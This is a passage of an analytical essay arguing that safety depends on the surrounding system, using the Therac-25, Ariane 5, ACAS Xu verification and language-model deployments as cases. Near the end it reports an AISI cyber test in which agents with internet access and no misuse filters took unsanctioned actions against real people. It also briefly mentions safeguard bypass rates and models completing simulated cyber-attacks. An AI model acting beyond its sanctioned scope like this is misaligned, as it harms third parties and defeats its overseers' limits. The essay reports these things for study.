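Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died on 1 May. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then reproduced the malfunction with the operator and found that it appeared only when the editing was fast. An engineer at the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could not reproduce it until Hager explained this. Because the malfunction depended on speed, the operator's practice at the keyboard had made the accident more likely.

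The Tyler accidents were two of six known overdoses:

| Date | Place | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Nobody investigated carefully at the time |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | AECL suspected a faulty switch; Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | AECL said an overdose was impossible; the hospital recorded "cause unknown" |
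| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The editing fault |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The editing fault |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | A different software fault |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL improved the switches that reported the turntable's position and told hospitals that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. According to Leveson and Turner, this claim was one reason the staff at Yakima did not believe their first patient had received an overdose.

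Saltzer (1996) explains the second Yakima accident in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*. The program kept adding one to a counter, and any value except zero meant that the turntable's position needed checking. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only 256 values, so every 256th addition brought it back to zero. If the operator pressed the "set" key at that moment, the program skipped the check, and the beam could come on while the turntable was still in the position meant only for lining up the patient.

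### Blown fuses in Chicago

The Therac-20, an older machine, could also treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. A school of radiation therapy in Chicago had one, and whenever a new class of students started using it, its fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. Then the trouble stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, noticed that new students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. He experimented and found that certain sequences of corrections coincided with the blown fuses. The cause was the same fault that had killed the patients in Tyler.

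On the Therac-20 the fault was only a nuisance, as Leveson and Turner put it, because independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The circuits masked the fault, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. Blown fuses were a sign of the fault, but nobody understood this until the Tyler accidents. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these hardware safeguards in the Therac-25 and relied more on software instead.

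### A number too large for 16 bits

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. They measured the rocket's orientation and movement and sent the results to the main computer, which steered the rocket. According to the official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the systems' design was practically the same as that of a unit already flying on Ariane 4.

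Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors while the rocket stood on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for a while after lift-off because, in rare cases, a countdown stopped in its last few seconds. A normal realignment would then take at least 45 minutes, and the rocket might miss its chance to launch that day. Keeping the function running for 50 seconds avoided the delay, and this proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

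The alignment function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program stored this number in a 64-bit format that allows very large values, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Any value outside that range would cause an error.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error, but they protected only four because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, either had a physical limit or would stay well within range. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the units.

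The board reconstructed the flight from data and from the two units, which searchers recovered from the swamp and savanna near the launch site. In seconds before or after the command to ignite the main engine:

- **3 seconds before:** The units enter flight mode, and the alignment function's 50 seconds begin.
- **About 7 seconds after:** The rocket lifts off.
- **36.7 seconds:** The horizontal bias goes out of range in the standby unit, and its computer shuts down.
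- **About 0.05 seconds later:** The active unit's computer shuts down for the same reason. It sends out diagnostic data, which the main computer treats as flight data.
- **Over the next two seconds:** The main computer swivels the nozzles as far as they will go, to correct a deviation that has not happened. The rocket veers sharply.
- **39 seconds:** Air pressure tears the boosters away from the main stage, which triggers the self-destruct system at an altitude of about 4 kilometres.

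If the units had lasted another ten seconds, the alignment function would have switched itself off.

A standby unit helps against random breakdowns because two units rarely break at the same time. But neither of these units had broken. They were as nearly identical as engineers could make them, and they reacted in the same way to the acceleration of the rocket that carried them both. The specification made matters worse by requiring a unit to shut down after any error. The designers had assumed that an error would mean faulty hardware in one unit, and that the other could take over.

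### How close were the copies?

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 were not duplicates, even in their software. Both programs descended from the software of an earlier machine, the Therac-6. A French company, CGR, adapted it for the Therac-20. AECL adapted it separately for the Therac-25 but also borrowed Therac-20 routines for electron treatment. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowing. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that AECL reused much of the Therac-20's software, but the two programs had different responsibilities and controlled different hardware. The machines shared a fault and probably some of the code that contained it.

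A fairer test is to imagine one machine at two times. If somebody disconnected the protective circuits on the Therac-20 in Chicago, its program would stay exactly the same, but a student's unusual correction that used to blow a fuse might now injure a patient.

The Ariane units are much closer to duplicates. The software was nearly the same on both rockets, and the main difference was the trajectory. The countdown also differed slightly, with Ariane 4's unit entering flight mode nine seconds before ignition and Ariane 5's three seconds before. After the accident, investigators ran the software on a ground computer using the lost flight's actual trajectory, and the simulation reproduced the failure.

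The cases also differ in whether the error occurred in the earlier system. In Chicago, the students regularly triggered the Therac-20's fault, and the circuits stopped the beam each time. On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias stayed within range, so no error occurred. The Therac fault was a defect in both machines, because hospitals want a machine's settings to match its screen. The Ariane conversion was good enough for Ariane 4 and became dangerous only on a faster rocket.

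It may have been good enough partly by luck. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off.

A defender of the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis could correctly say that the software on both rockets had the same disposition to stop if the horizontal bias exceeded 32,767. But the people launching a rocket want to know whether the software is disposed to stop on that rocket's trajectory. The two copies differed in that disposition, just as a body's weight differs between the Earth and the Moon.

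### Reliable parts and safe systems

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac accidents, has argued for decades that no component is safe by itself. Leveson and Turner wrote in 1993 that safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. In her 2017 essay, Leveson adds that we can't determine whether software is safe by looking at the software alone.

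Part of the argument is that people confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause harm. According to Leveson, engineers could once treat the two as roughly the same because electromechanical machines were simple enough to test almost exhaustively. Testing removed design errors before a machine went into use, so the main remaining danger was that a part would wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but it can reliably follow a specification that is itself mistaken.

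The Ariane units were reliable in this sense. Leveson points out in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that both shut down as their designers had intended. The same essay describes the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost during its descent to Mars. Sensors in its legs were designed to detect contact with the ground, but they also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody wrote it into the software's requirements. The software most probably treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up, so the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

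The Therac-20 in Chicago, by contrast, was unreliable but safe. It kept breaking down, and each breakdown protected the person under the beam.

A calculation that covers only reliability can make a dangerous machine look safe. In 1983, AECL analyzed the safety of the Therac-25 and estimated a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure. The analysis excluded any remaining programming errors and apparently considered only hardware failures.

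Even if Leveson's thesis is right, we can still learn something about safety by examining software. A careful reader could have discovered from the Therac-25 code that it missed late corrections, and from the Ariane code the exact value at which the conversion would fail. These are facts about a program's response function, so they are true of every copy. But the code couldn't have shown a reader how fast operators type, how fast a new rocket will accelerate, or whether a fuse will blow before anyone gets hurt.

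Steve Ward, whose ideas for class discussion appear in Saltzer's notes, proposed a thought experiment that challenges the thesis more strongly. In it, one small piece of software controls both the mode and the turntable and can send only commands from a fixed table of safe ones, so it could never combine the X-ray current with the electron position. It seems reasonable to trust such a module much more than the Therac-25's program, even before anyone installs it. Still, the commands are safe only because of what the hardware does when it receives them, and miswiring could make them unsafe, as it did with the traffic-light controller.

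### Was it just bad software?

A programmer might say that mistakes in the two programs caused these accidents and that surroundings had nothing to do with them. On this view, if the programmers had done their jobs properly, nobody would have been hurt and the rocket would have reached orbit.

Much of this is true of the Therac-25. One person wrote its software over several years, apparently with very little documentation, and the editing fault was a plain coding error. Leveson and Turner call the case unusual in this respect, since most accidents involving computers come from mistakes in what the software was required to do. The Therac-25 is therefore a slightly awkward example for Leveson's broader claim.

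However, the coding error can't explain why patients died in Tyler and not in Chicago, because both machines had it. The difference was in the hardware around the program. Leveson and Turner add that if software error were the whole cause, we could prevent such accidents only by writing perfect software, which is impossible, or by using none. Correcting one fault at a time also failed to prevent accidents. AECL was still negotiating its corrections for the Tyler fault with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when the counter at Yakima caused another overdose.

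The FDA concluded that nobody could rely on software alone to keep the machine safe. AECL then added a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was dangerously high, whatever the software was doing. Edward Miller, an FDA official, wrote afterwards that the agency could not be certain all the software faults were gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

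The objection has some official support in the Ariane case, since Lions blames "specification and design errors" in the software. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, reports a more specific version from supporters of Design by Contract, a programming method that they claimed would probably have prevented the loss. Programmers who use it write down the conditions that must hold before each routine runs. For the conversion, the condition would have been that the horizontal bias fits into 16 bits.

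Writing this down would have been a good idea, but somebody would still have had to compare the condition with Ariane 5's trajectory to see that the rocket would break it. The board believed that a ground test with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the failure, but nobody ran one, mainly because the trajectory was missing from the specification. The engineers did simulate many complete flights, but they used substitute software in place of the two real units, partly because the units had already passed their own tests.

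Le Lann, in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, goes further and denies that the software was the cause. The title refers to an imaginary rocket that flies like Ariane 5 but, like Ariane 4, still needs alignment after lift-off. The software on the lost flight suited only that rocket. Le Lann argues that inspecting the code could not have revealed this, whether or not the alignment function had a bug, because only someone who knew how Ariane 5 worked could say that the function was useless after lift-off.

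This seems too strong, because a protected conversion would have saved the rocket even with the useless function running. But Le Lann is right that correcting the code was not the only remedy. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of its response, lists among the changes to the units switching off the alignment function after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault. The next two flights had the function switched off after lift-off, and the guidance failure did not recur. As Le Lann observes, no repair to the alignment code could explain this, because that code was no longer running after lift-off.

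## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked alone and in closed loop

Ariane's guidance units had passed their own tests before they flew on the new rocket. A proof can cover situations that nobody has tested, and researchers can now prove properties of small neural networks. But a proof about a network alone may not show whether the aircraft carrying it will collide. This was true of proofs about an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

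### A table of advice and 45 networks

When another aircraft, called the intruder, comes near a drone, ACAS Xu gives the drone one of five pieces of advice. "Clear of conflict" means that it need not turn. The others are a weak turn to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn either way, at 3 degrees per second.

The designers worked out this advice in advance. Julian (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explains that they modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next situations with certain probabilities. They then used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score every piece of advice in every situation, and stored the scores in a table. The table was too big for aircraft computers. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability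 of Safety Nets*, the raw scores need hundreds of gigabytes, and even a version about 180 times smaller needs over 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory.

Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table. The prototype has 45 of them, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder
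- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's nose
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed

Two further facts, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, determine which network runs. The previous advice has five possibilities and the designers chose nine values for the time, so there are 5 × 9 = 45 networks. Each network outputs a score for each piece of advice, and the drone receives the advice with the lowest score.

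### What Reluplex proved

A network's inputs can vary continuously, so no finite number of tests covers them all. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to cover them by proof, for networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 internal units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total, or passes on zero if the total is negative. If we knew which units were passing on zero, the network would reduce to a linear formula, but there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The Reluplex program searches for an input that violates a stated property. It leaves most units undecided and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

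One of the ten properties they tested, φ₃, is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In symbols, let *N*ₐ(*x*) be the score that the network gives to advice *a* for input *x*. Then for every *x* with

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, or within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead
- ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly the opposite heading
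- a drone speed of at least 980 feet per second and an intruder speed of at least 960,

the score *N*(clear of conflict) is greater than the lowest of the five scores.

Reluplex proved φ₃ for all 42 networks the property was meant to cover, in a total of about eight hours. Another property failed for 35 networks, though Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. One search found an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the table, and the team planned to correct this by retraining. These results concern a network's response function, so they hold for every copy of that network.

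They do not establish that the drone will miss the intruder. At the speeds in φ₃, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. In that time, a strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways. If they are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

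### One controller in two machines

To see what is missing, suppose a controller has to keep a drone at a set height. Let *x* be the height error in metres, positive when the drone is too high. The controller's command is *u* = −1.5*x*, and the next error is *x* + *bu*, where *b* measures how strongly the drone responds to a command.

If *b* = 1, the next error is *x* − 1.5*x* = −0.5*x*, so the error halves at each step. If *b* = 1.5, perhaps because the drone is carrying a lighter load, the next error is *x* − 2.25*x* = −1.25*x*, so the error grows by a quarter at each step. Starting 8 metres too high:

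| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in metres if *b* = 1 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Error in metres if *b* = 1.5 | 8 | −10 | 12.5 | −15.6 | 19.5 |

The controller is the same in both rows. We could prove that its command always opposes the error in exact proportion to it, and the proof would hold for both drones. But the error is multiplied by 1 − 1.5*b* at each step, so it shrinks only if *b* is between 0 and 4/3, and *b* is not part of the controller.

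The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) writes a closed loop as *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*)), where π is the controller and *f* is the rule for how the machine moves. In a closed loop, the controller's output changes the situation that it next receives as input. A proof about π alone leaves out *f*, which for ACAS Xu describes how both aircraft move in the second after each piece of advice. The advice also helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next.

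### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the prototype networks safe in closed loop. They made several assumptions in the system's favour:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The drone follows all advice exactly and immediately.
- The drone flies at a constant speed and receives new advice every second.
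- The intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed.

A real system would have to face much worse conditions, but a failure under these conditions can't be due to a noisy sensor or a swerving intruder. They used the speed ranges for which the designers had trained the networks, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, beyond the networks' operating range.

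Instead of following every possible encounter forwards, Bak and Tran started from the collisions and worked backwards:

1. They divided all the possible near-collisions into small cells, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last piece of advice, and whether the aircraft had been at the same altitude throughout. Their first grid had 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advice that the drone was following.
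3. They ran the networks on those earlier situations, rounded to the nearest point on a grid, and discarded any in which the network would have given different advice.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3, going back a second at a time. If no earlier situations were left, nothing could lead to that collision. If the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the search had found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.
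5. They replayed each such path on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collided, they made the grid finer and searched again.

The search usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute.

In the most worrying one, the drone is flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder is coming up from behind at 1,100. They are at the same altitude, but the drone has already cleared the intruder's path. By our calculation from Bak and Tran's starting positions and speeds, the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both flew straight. For seven seconds the advice is "clear of conflict". Then, with the intruder still ten miles away, the advice changes to a weak right turn. The drone keeps turning right for most of the next minute, through almost 90 degrees, and ends up about 250 feet from the intruder.

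The proof of φ₃ does not apply to this encounter, because φ₃ covers only drones flying at 980 feet per second or more. It would be hard to find any advice in the sequence that was plainly wrong by itself. A weak turn away from a distant aircraft looks harmless, and is dangerous only because of where the drone is a minute later.

Another counterexample lasts 159 seconds. Near the end, the intruder passes directly behind the drone, and θ jumps from −180 degrees to 180 degrees, although the aircraft have hardly moved. At that moment the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think this jump in the input probably causes the collision.

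These encounters are unusual, since an intruder at 1,100 feet per second is flying at roughly the speed of sound and few drones will ever meet one. Designers often judge such systems by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system. A system can do well by that measure and still cause some collisions. The counterexamples therefore refute the claim that the networks are safe throughout the range of speeds they were trained for, but they do not show that a drone would be safer without the networks.

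Simulation is also a poor way to find the rarer failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation. Batches averaged about 17 near-collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but it took about 14 batches to find one when they started at different altitudes.

### Fast drones and slow drones

Many of the counterexamples involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and tried again. This time the proof succeeded, covering 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. When they allowed slightly lower speeds, they found a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof is for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid, so anyone relying on it would have to install the rounding too.

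Suppose a manufacturer installs identical copies of the rounded system in two drones, one that always flies at over 1,000 feet per second and one that flies at 114. Under Bak and Tran's assumptions, the first copy will never guide its drone into a near-collision, but the second sometimes will. As with the saw and its guard, both copies are disposed to prevent collisions *when the drone flies at over 1,000 feet per second*. This disposition is of little use to the owner of the slow drone, or to most owners, since even airliners normally cruise more slowly than that.

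The intruder's speed also matters. With the drone at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. A drone's owner can choose how fast it flies but can't control the intruder's speed.

These results concern the prototype networks, not the fielded ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran did not test the table, so it is unclear whether the networks failed because they copied it badly or because the table itself gives bad advice in these encounters.

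Errors a network makes in copying the table can be corrected. Christensen and colleagues combine a network with a small table of corrections, which they call a Safety Net. They run the network on every entry in the original table and store the right answer wherever the network gets it wrong. They tried this on two simpler open-source systems inspired by early prototypes of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. Their best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the corrections covered the rest. They describe this as a guarantee of fully correct outputs, but "correct" here means matching the table, so a perfect copy would repeat any advice in the table that would turn a drone into an intruder's path.

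### Closed-loop proofs in 2026

Researchers still use the 45 networks to compare tools that check a network alone, as in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026). Tools that check closed loops have a separate annual competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, in which four tools attempted 12 problems, including a car's cruise control, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking with another.

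Most of these tools work forwards from a set of possible situations. They calculate a region that is certain to contain every situation the system could be in a moment later, then repeat the calculation from that region. If the region never includes a dangerous situation, the system is safe. If it does, the system may be unsafe, or the region may just be too large. In the docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but the regions grew so quickly that no tool could prove anything about the full problem.

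The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach did best, each settling 21 cases by either proving that the system met its requirement or finding a violation. CORA settled one of these only for a smaller range of starting positions. It verified the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took almost an hour. But the controllers are still small, with at most about a thousand units and five hidden layers.

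In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) adapt fast methods developed for networks alone so that one calculation covers the network and the machine. Their tool handled 10 of the previous year's 12 test cases, more than any rival they compared, but not the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft. They used versions of the problems in which time advances in discrete steps, and they warn that success in continuous time does not automatically carry over to these versions.

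For much larger networks, engineers can try to avoid the problem. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) deals with planning networks that have millions of units, far too many to verify directly. It uses a small, verified controller to follow the large network's plans and proves that the resulting motion is safe.

One competition problem uses VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The intruder starts about 130 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending towards it. VerticalCAS fails the test if the two altitudes come within 100 feet of each other in the next ten seconds. The test is strict because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally.

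The advice does not fix exactly what the pilot does. After "do not descend", for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at anything from a quarter to a third of the strength of gravity. The competitors tried a pilot who always chooses the middle option and one who always chooses the worst:

| Initial rate of descent (feet per second) | Middle choice | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | passes | passes |
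| 22.5 | passes | fails |
| 25.5 | fails | fails |
| 28.5 | fails | fails |

In the second row, the networks and starting positions are the same, and the pilot's choices determine the result. A certificate for the networks would therefore have to include an assumption about the pilot, just as a contract between the networks and the pilot would.

### Checking the equations

A closed-loop proof applies to a machine only if the machine moves as the equations describe. The competition takes its equations as given, and some are far from realistic. Its airplane problem, for example, sets both the aircraft's mass and the strength of gravity to 1.

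The treatment of time can also change the answer. In another problem, a controller has to bring a pendulum within a certain range of angles and keep it there. Three tools verified this for a controller that reads the pendulum's position every 0.05 seconds and holds its command steady in between. A fourth tool, immrax, modeled a controller that responds continuously and reported that the pendulum misses the range. Akinwande and colleagues also found a failure when the pendulum's own motion advanced in jumps. Before choosing which result to believe, an engineer has to know that a digital controller on a real pendulum would be closest to the first version.

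A proof can allow for inaccuracies in the equations. Akinwande and colleagues add a disturbance term to the equation for the next state, and the proof must succeed for every disturbance up to a stated size. In the drone height example, suppose measurements show only that *b* is between 0.9 and 1.2. The factor 1 − 1.5*b* is then between −0.8 and −0.35, so the height error shrinks by at least a fifth at each step. If *b* might be as high as 1.4, the factor could be −1.1, and the proof would fail.

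Someone still has to measure how wrong the equations could be. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) try to measure the difference between a simulator and the real system. For machines that rely on cameras or similar sensors, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines statistical methods with proof. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set limits that future errors will rarely exceed, but it assumes that future data will resemble past data. The work on motion planners notes that feedback often breaks this assumption, because a controller's commands affect where the machine goes and therefore what data it collects.

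In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) verify a controller in simulation and then try it on a real machine. They train the controller while gradually enlarging the range of starting conditions over which statistical checks find it safe. They report that the size of this range indicates how good a controller is before anyone installs it in a robot.

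*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes hardware tests of controllers that had already passed verification. The researchers could not reset the machines often enough to cover every situation, so they concentrated on difficult ones. Some controllers were purely neural, while others added a neural correction to a conventional controller built from a model of the machine. The combined controllers did better in a detailed simulation that used the manufacturer's own model, but the purely neural ones did better on real machines, mainly because the conventional part performed badly wherever the machine differed from the model it was built from.

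## One language model in different deployments

Unlike an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and can give only five pieces of advice, a language model accepts text on any subject, and people decide what to do with its output. A company can run identical copies of one model as a school tutor, a customer-service assistant and a programmer at the same time. The copies share their *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how likely each possible continuation of a text is. If safety depends only on the weights, a laboratory can test one copy and learn how safe all of them are.

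### The email and the page behind the link

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask a meaningful safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. This extends Leveson's long-standing argument about software to language models.

Their main example is phishing, a kind of email fraud. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to follow a link or open an attachment. Honest businesses send emails like that every day. The harmful part is the attachment or the web page, which the fraudster never has to show to the model. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

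Suppose a shop's marketing manager and a fraudster send identical requests to two copies of a model with the same weights, and receive identical emails. The manager's link leads to a sale, and the fraudster's leads to a page that steals passwords. Only the fraudster's copy has helped to steal passwords, because of a web page that was in neither copy's input.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two more examples. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary laboratory biology, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading context afterwards, which can work better than lying. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts caused 50 times as much vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

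They allow exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. At first they also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell who has consented. They limit their argument mainly to deliberate or careless misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents.

The argument depends on what the model isn't shown, which has changed somewhat since 2024. Many models now work as *agents*, with software that lets them use tools, such as a web browser, over many steps. An agent could open the fraudster's link and refuse to continue, but the fraudster could avoid this by asking for the email before building the page. The argument is weakest when one agent builds the page, sends the emails and collects the passwords, because that agent has plenty of evidence of fraud.

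Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testers shouldn't bother asking whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. If so, every copy of every model shares this property after all, but it is as uninformative as water's disposition to drown people. Copies can still differ in whether the emails they write will actually hurt anyone, which is what a bank or a police force would want to know.

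### Where to intervene

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it or the way people deploy it. On this view, choosing between these options takes skill, and blanket statements that rule out either one don't help.

This claim is about where to act, which is a separate question from what safety depends on. People can lower their weight by dieting, even though weight also depends on the strength of local gravity. Similarly, a developer might reduce the danger in almost every deployment by training a model to refuse requests for nerve-gas recipes, but the remaining danger would still vary between deployments.

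Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training and testing models can be useful. They disagree with O'Keefe mostly about emphasis, since they want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review a customer's account, because hundreds of requests together may reveal a purpose that no single request does. The company can't do this if it publishes the weights and customers run the model on their own computers.

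### Unable to do harm anywhere

A stronger argument for treating safety as a property of the model applies to harms it cannot do in any surroundings. If a model's response function never yields a particular harm, no copy can do that harm anywhere, and this safety is intrinsic. Similarly, the body in our Moon example had the response function 70*g*, so its weight changed with the field, but an object with no mass would weigh nothing in any field.

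The argument is valid, and its premise is clearly true for some programs. For example, a small model that can only translate weather reports cannot help anyone design a virus. The premise is harder to establish for more capable models.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes this "inability" argument as one developers might use in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to show that the model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, doubt that anyone could show this convincingly without understanding how the model works inside, and they consider that understanding unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models.

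Testers can try only some settings, and a model that fails in those may succeed in others. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power. The weights stay the same, so failure under a tight limit shows only that the model cannot do the task under that limit.

Other people and programs can also supply what a model lacks. The model in the phishing example never steals a password, but it writes the email that makes the theft possible. A developer's claim that a model cannot cause a harm *by itself* may therefore be true and still give victims little protection. The stronger claim, that the model cannot contribute to the harm at all, is true of very few useful models.

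Further training, called fine-tuning, raises a different problem because it changes the weights. AISI studied biological models whose training data had been filtered to remove dangerous material. The filtering worked, but its effects might not survive fine-tuning, which anyone who downloads published weights can do. The original model was unable to do the harm, even if a fine-tuned version can, because the two are not duplicates. Similarly, liquid water is unable to break, even though it can freeze into ice that breaks.

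Inability arguments also become harder to make as models improve. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. In 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish, so nobody could honestly use the template for either model.

### Upstream and downstream safety

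McDermid and colleagues use a river as a metaphor for two traditions of safety work. *Downstream* safety is traditional engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it. Their example is the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use on them. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who must be able to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance.

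Developers of large AI models mostly practise *upstream* safety. They test what a model can do, such as help with a cyber-attack or evade human control, and retrain it or add safeguards if the results are worrying. They focus much less on any particular use. McDermid and colleagues observe that attempts to get around a model's safeguards may succeed tens of per cent of the time, while engineers of dangerous machinery may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours. They add that even this comparison means little without a context. A bypassed safeguard matters less in a program that writes birthday poems than in one that recommends drug doses.

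The two kinds of work fit together if upstream testers study a model's response function and downstream engineers find out which environments it will be used in. McDermid and colleagues tentatively propose that upstream testers should describe general ways models go wrong, so that downstream engineers can interpret them for each product. For example, models often do worse on data unlike their training data. An engineer adapting a self-driving car from France to Germany would have to check whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same have the same meaning and size, since a smaller sign is harder to detect from far away.

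They also warn that an AI system used to check another may miss exactly the mistakes it is supposed to catch, because two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. Exact copies share all their limitations, just as Ariane's standby unit shared the fault of the active one. This similarity lets a laboratory learn about many copies by studying one, but it also makes the copies poor safeguards for each other.

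### A cyber test with a live internet connection

A model's surroundings can change what its output causes, as the page behind the link does. They can also change the output itself, because text from other people and programs becomes part of the model's input. An accident in July 2026 and the experiments that followed help separate these two effects.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of whether seven models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Staff had left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers normally add to prevent misuse. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

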